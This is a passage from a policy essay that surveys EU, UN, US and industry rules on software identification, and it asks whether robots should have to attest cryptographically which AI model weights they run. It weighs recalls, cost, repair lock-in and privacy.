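### Europe's rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to apply by then. The start date is 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists the correction that moved it. Under the regulation, a machine must:

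- identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make that information easily accessible at all times
- protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption
- collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration
- log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload

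These rules cover weights only if the robot's safety depends on them. A vision-language-action model might decide how to pick up a box while a separate controller with its own sensors stops the arm when a person comes near. The maker could then argue that the robot doesn't need those particular weights to operate safely. But if the model also recognises people and slows the arm, its weights would be safety software, or at least safety-critical data.

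Even in the second design, a version number on the robot's screen would probably satisfy the regulation, which doesn't require a hash, a signature or a root of trust. An intruder who controls the computer could make the screen show any version. The five-year log is only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. It isn't meant for the warehouse's owner.

An authority can also request the source code or programming logic of safety software. But the regulation defines source code as written in a programming language that humans can understand, and a model's billions of weights don't fit that definition. An inspector might therefore receive the program that loads the model but not the model itself.

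Makers assess most machines themselves, but an independent testing organisation has to take part in the assessment if a system with "self-evolving" behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function. It isn't obvious whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before delivery.

The warehouse could also take on legal duties by changing the model. If it installs weights that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and the new risks require extra guards or similar protection, the change may count as a "substantial modification". A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the parts the change affects.

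### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. As adopted in 2024, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027, ten months after the warehouse's new robots would arrive.

This law is more likely to cover weights, because it requires makers to protect data and configuration as well as programs, whether or not they affect safety. A product must also report corruption and be able to receive security updates. If the robot can't do its job without a model on the maker's server, the law treats that server as part of the product.

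However, the Act protects against changes the user hasn't authorised. It wouldn't help a regulator who suspects the user, or give the owner a way to detect that the maker shipped different weights from the start. Makers must list their software components, but the list need only cover the top-level ones, and they don't have to publish it.

Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific about models. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including attacks on training data and pre-trained components. But an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved machinery to the group of products that mainly follow their own sector's laws, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to robots that the EU regulates as machines. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

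EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French occupational-risk organisation, says the effect of the move will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

The amendment also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as biometric identification now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

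Not every robot model will be high-risk. The amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The failure of a model that moves a heavy arm near people could endanger them, but a maker could argue that it wouldn't if the robot has a good independent safety controller. To be high-risk, a model must also be part of a kind of product that requires independent assessment.

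Surgical robots are medical devices, to which the AI Act still applies directly. A maker that sells at least one robot of a given type before its rules take effect can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Makers and authorities will have to decide whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

### The software number in cars

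UN Regulation 156, on software updates, gives car regulators a standard way to ask which software a vehicle has by creating the RX software identification number (RXSWIN). The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so the identifier for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, is R79SWIN. In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

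A carmaker that uses these numbers works like this:

1. The carmaker lists all the software that affects an approved feature, such as steering. It records the version of each item, along with data for checking its integrity, such as a hash.
2. It gives the whole set one identification number.
3. The car provides that number through its diagnostic port. If the car doesn't store the number, the carmaker must declare the software versions to the approval authority.
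4. An inspector reads the number and compares it with the vehicle's approval.

The regulation counts data as software, so it covers model weights. But if a carmaker retrains its lane-keeping model, for example, it must change the number only if the new weights change the steering enough to require a new or extended approval. Otherwise the number can stay the same, so two cars with different weights can show the same number.

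The carmaker's register should list the new weights and their hash. An inspector could ask to see the register, but the car doesn't have to provide a hash for comparison or sign its software identification number. Regulation 156 requires protection against unauthorised changes to that number, but the inspector still relies on the car's software to report it correctly.

UN Regulation 155, which has the same EU start dates, covers cybersecurity more broadly. It requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing risks throughout a vehicle's life, including tampering with software and data. An authority audits that system, but the regulation doesn't require the car to prove what software and data it contains.

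### American rules on origin and updates

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, bans passenger vehicles whose communication or self-driving software comes from companies with certain links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communication hardware follows with model year 2030.

Carmakers and importers submit declarations that they comply, relying heavily on what their suppliers tell them, and must keep supporting records for ten years. A self-driving model could fall under the ban as part of the driving software, but the rule doesn't require a hash of its weights, and the declaration of origin remains true even if an American developer replaces the weights every week.

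Medical-device rules cover model changes in more detail. A maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI, the maker can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could create. The maker can then retrain the model within the approved plan without another review.

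One approval can cover several sets of weights, as one number can in cars. A hospital that knows its scanner has FDA clearance may therefore not know which AI model the scanner is running.

Since March 2023, makers of internet-capable medical devices have also had to give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for fixing vulnerabilities. Nonbinding FDA guidance recommends checking the signatures on software and firmware. These rules don't require a scanner to send the signed report Trzupek imagined, which a regulator would compare with the cleared version.

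### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Compliance is voluntary, though buyers often require it.

Some robot makers already offer an identity check for safety settings. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, displays a short checksum of the settings on the operator's screen. If someone changes a speed limit, the checksum changes, and a technician can compare it with the one noted when the robot was installed. This works well for detecting accidental changes, but it relies on the robot's own software and doesn't cover an AI model on a separate computer.

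IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, comes closer to covering weights. Its part on components, IEC 62443-4-2, requires embedded devices to check, before use, the integrity of the software and configuration data they need to start and run. At higher security levels, the device must also use a root of trust to check who supplied the software and data. A buyer could reasonably argue that weights are data the robot needs to run.

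A certification body can test whether a product has these functions. The warehouse would learn from the certificate that this type of robot can check its software, but not which software robot 12 loaded this morning. The standard requires devices to record and report the results of integrity checks, but an outside verifier doesn't get signed evidence that it can judge independently.

### Formats for reporting a model

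A law that required proof of which model a device is running would need a common format for that proof. The most advanced candidate is a general format for hashed components. The IESG, which steers the IETF's technical work, has approved it as a Proposed Standard. A component can be firmware, a program in memory or data in a file system, so a maker could use the format to report the hash of a weights file in an EAT, the signed device report described earlier.

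Work specific to AI is less mature. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes standard fields for the hash of a model's weights and structure, its training data and the rules for its inputs. An agent with two models would report each one separately. For a cloud model with secret weights, the agent would report a name, and the provider would vouch for it. The proposal leaves prompts and tools for later, and makers would still have to agree on how to arrange a model's files before hashing them.

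*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for a single answer, which contains hashes of the model, the request and the response and links them to a report from protected hardware. Tsyrulnikov cautions that the model's hash doesn't by itself prove the server loaded or ran that model. The receipt also doesn't prove the response came from the request. This version covers only Amazon and Intel server technologies and leaves out GPUs, so a robot with a Jetson Thor couldn't use it.

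Two more proposals address related problems. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) aims to link training data, signed weights, quantization and each output in one chain of evidence. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) is meant to let an agent prove that it runs an authorised model without revealing sensitive data.

Legislators couldn't sensibly refer to any of the four AI proposals yet. All four come from individuals, not from an IETF working group. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and three had reached their stated expiry dates by early October 2026.

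CoSAI's governing board approved the group's paper on model signing in September 2025. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes the paper as practical help for organisations, and no company has to follow it. The Trusted Computing Group maintains the specifications for TPMs and DICE, but its May 2026 article on AI is about data centres and doesn't define a way to report weights.

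*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes to a computer after start-up. The draft comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, and two companies. It covers protected computers in the cloud and in industry, including some controllers at the edge of a factory network. The computer would repeatedly check its hardware and firmware, installed software, and running programs, and report a pass, an alert or a failure for each.

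The program that checks the evidence runs inside or next to the protected environment, because sending gigabytes of memory to an outside verifier would be slow and could expose private data. This arrangement suits a cloud customer who chooses the program, but if the robot's maker chose it, the warehouse would again have to trust the maker.

### How large the gap is

The rules differ in who checks them and in what an outsider gets to see:

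| Rule | Who checks | Start date | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker; an independent body for some machine-learning safety functions; authorities after sale | 20 January 2027 | The identity of safety software; the log is for authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the maker; authorities after sale | 11 December 2027 for most duties | The maker's declaration; technical files are for authorities |
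| AI requirements for EU machinery | Depends on rules the Commission has to write | By 2 August 2028 | Not yet settled |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle approval authorities | July 2022 for new types in the EU, July 2024 for all new vehicles | An unsigned software number |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Commerce Department | Model year 2027 for software | Declarations of origin, which go to the department |
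| US medical-device cybersecurity law | FDA, before sale | March 2023 | A software list and security plan, which go to the FDA |
| ISO 10218 and IEC 62443-4-2 | The maker or a certification body | Voluntary; published in 2025 and 2019 | A certificate, if the maker obtained one |

The number in cars is the closest to what the warehouse needs, because an inspector can read it from the vehicle itself. To prove which model is running, the vehicle would also have to report a hash of the model's weights, sign it with a key from a root of trust, and include a nonce from the inspector. The technology for this exists, but none of these rules requires this kind of report.

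### The case for requiring proof

A warehouse could write such a requirement into its purchase contract. A large buyer might succeed, but a small one probably can't persuade a maker to redesign its start-up process. The people who work near the robot bear much of the risk if it runs an untested model, but they aren't parties to the contract. Safety law usually deals with this kind of problem by setting a minimum standard for everyone.

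Proof would also make recalls more reliable. The maker could compare signed reports from its robots with its own records to find any that had not loaded a fix they should have received. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar argument for data centres, where operators can use attestation to confirm that a repair has reached every machine.

The hardware needn't be expensive. *Infineon module protects robots from quantum attacks* (Rogerson, 2026) reports Infineon's estimate that a humanoid contains about $500 worth of semiconductors, covering everything from motor control to sensing. A TPM is only one part of that total. Gonzales and colleagues found that the delay at start-up is also small.

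Infineon expects regulation to increase demand for its security chips, so it has a commercial interest in such rules. But the price of the chip plausibly wouldn't be the main obstacle.

### The case against

Most of the cost would come from the work needed to support the chip. The maker has to create and certify an identity for each robot, publish reference values for every release and keep the whole system working for perhaps ten years. Someone also has to investigate false alarms. Large makers could spread this cost over thousands of robots, but a small one might leave the market.

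Makers are already preparing for the rules that start in January, but van der Zwaan (2026), whose company Solid Sands sells tools for checking compilers, writes that some still underestimate how much they have to change.

A legal duty could also come too early. If a law fixed one format now, makers might have to keep using it after researchers found a flaw. Many robots also compile their own engines, which may differ between machines, so a rule that every robot must match a published hash would fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

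Verifying which software a device runs may not show whether the device complies with the law. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Measuring emissions during ordinary driving exposed the fraud. Checking the software's hash wouldn't have, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. A regulator with a limited budget might likewise do more good by testing robots in working warehouses than by collecting their software hashes.

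I think this is a good argument against relying on hashes alone. But after road tests exposed the Volkswagen software, regulators still had to find out which cars had it and whether the repair had replaced it. Verifying model identity would let them do the same for robots.

### Repair, privacy and lock-in

The most serious objection is that makers could use attestation to control machines they have already sold. Suppose an independent technician replaces a broken motor controller in robot 12. The new part works, but its hash isn't on the maker's list, so the robot fails its check. If the law bans robots that fail, the owner has to buy the repair from the maker at whatever price it sets. The same would happen if the warehouse retrained the model to handle its own goods.

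Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, warn that if a service learns a device's make and version through attestation, it can refuse products from rival companies or force owners to replace old ones that still work. They propose that devices on the open internet withhold such details unless the owner has agreed to join a service that needs them. They accept that a company may need those details on its own network.

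By that standard, it is reasonable for the warehouse to check its own robots. It would be much harder to justify making a delivery robot identify its maker and software to every shop door it passes. Even without a serial number, a hash can make a robot recognisable. If robot 12 stores what it has learned from its own work in an adapter, its hash is probably unique, and anyone who receives its reports could track it from place to place.

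Ounsworth and Tschofenig suggest encrypting the evidence so that only approved verifiers can read it, and giving everyone else a short answer, such as whether the device meets a required standard. This would also hide lists of software versions from attackers.

Laws already restrict some of these practices. Oregon's 2024 repair law restricts "parts pairing", in which a maker's software rejects or limits replacement parts. An EU directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, restricts software that obstructs repairs without good reason. Both cover consumer products, so neither would protect the warehouse.

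Much of the danger comes from combining two duties that a law could keep separate: reporting truthfully which model a robot is running, and running only models that the maker has approved. A reporting duty alone would let the warehouse install its own model, as long as the robot reported the new hash and someone had tested the result. It would also help a buyer catch a maker that had installed the wrong weights, which an approval duty wouldn't do if the maker controlled the approved list.

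A narrow reporting duty seems justified for robots whose models perform safety functions, once there is a stable format for the reports. The owner should be able to choose the verifier, and authorities should have access when they investigate an accident. The case is weaker for robots with a good independent safety controller, because the benefit is smaller.

In the EU, the Commission has to write AI requirements for machinery, and these could include a duty to identify which model is running. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's rules on record-keeping and cybersecurity, but lets it decide whether a version number is enough or the robot must provide a signed hash.
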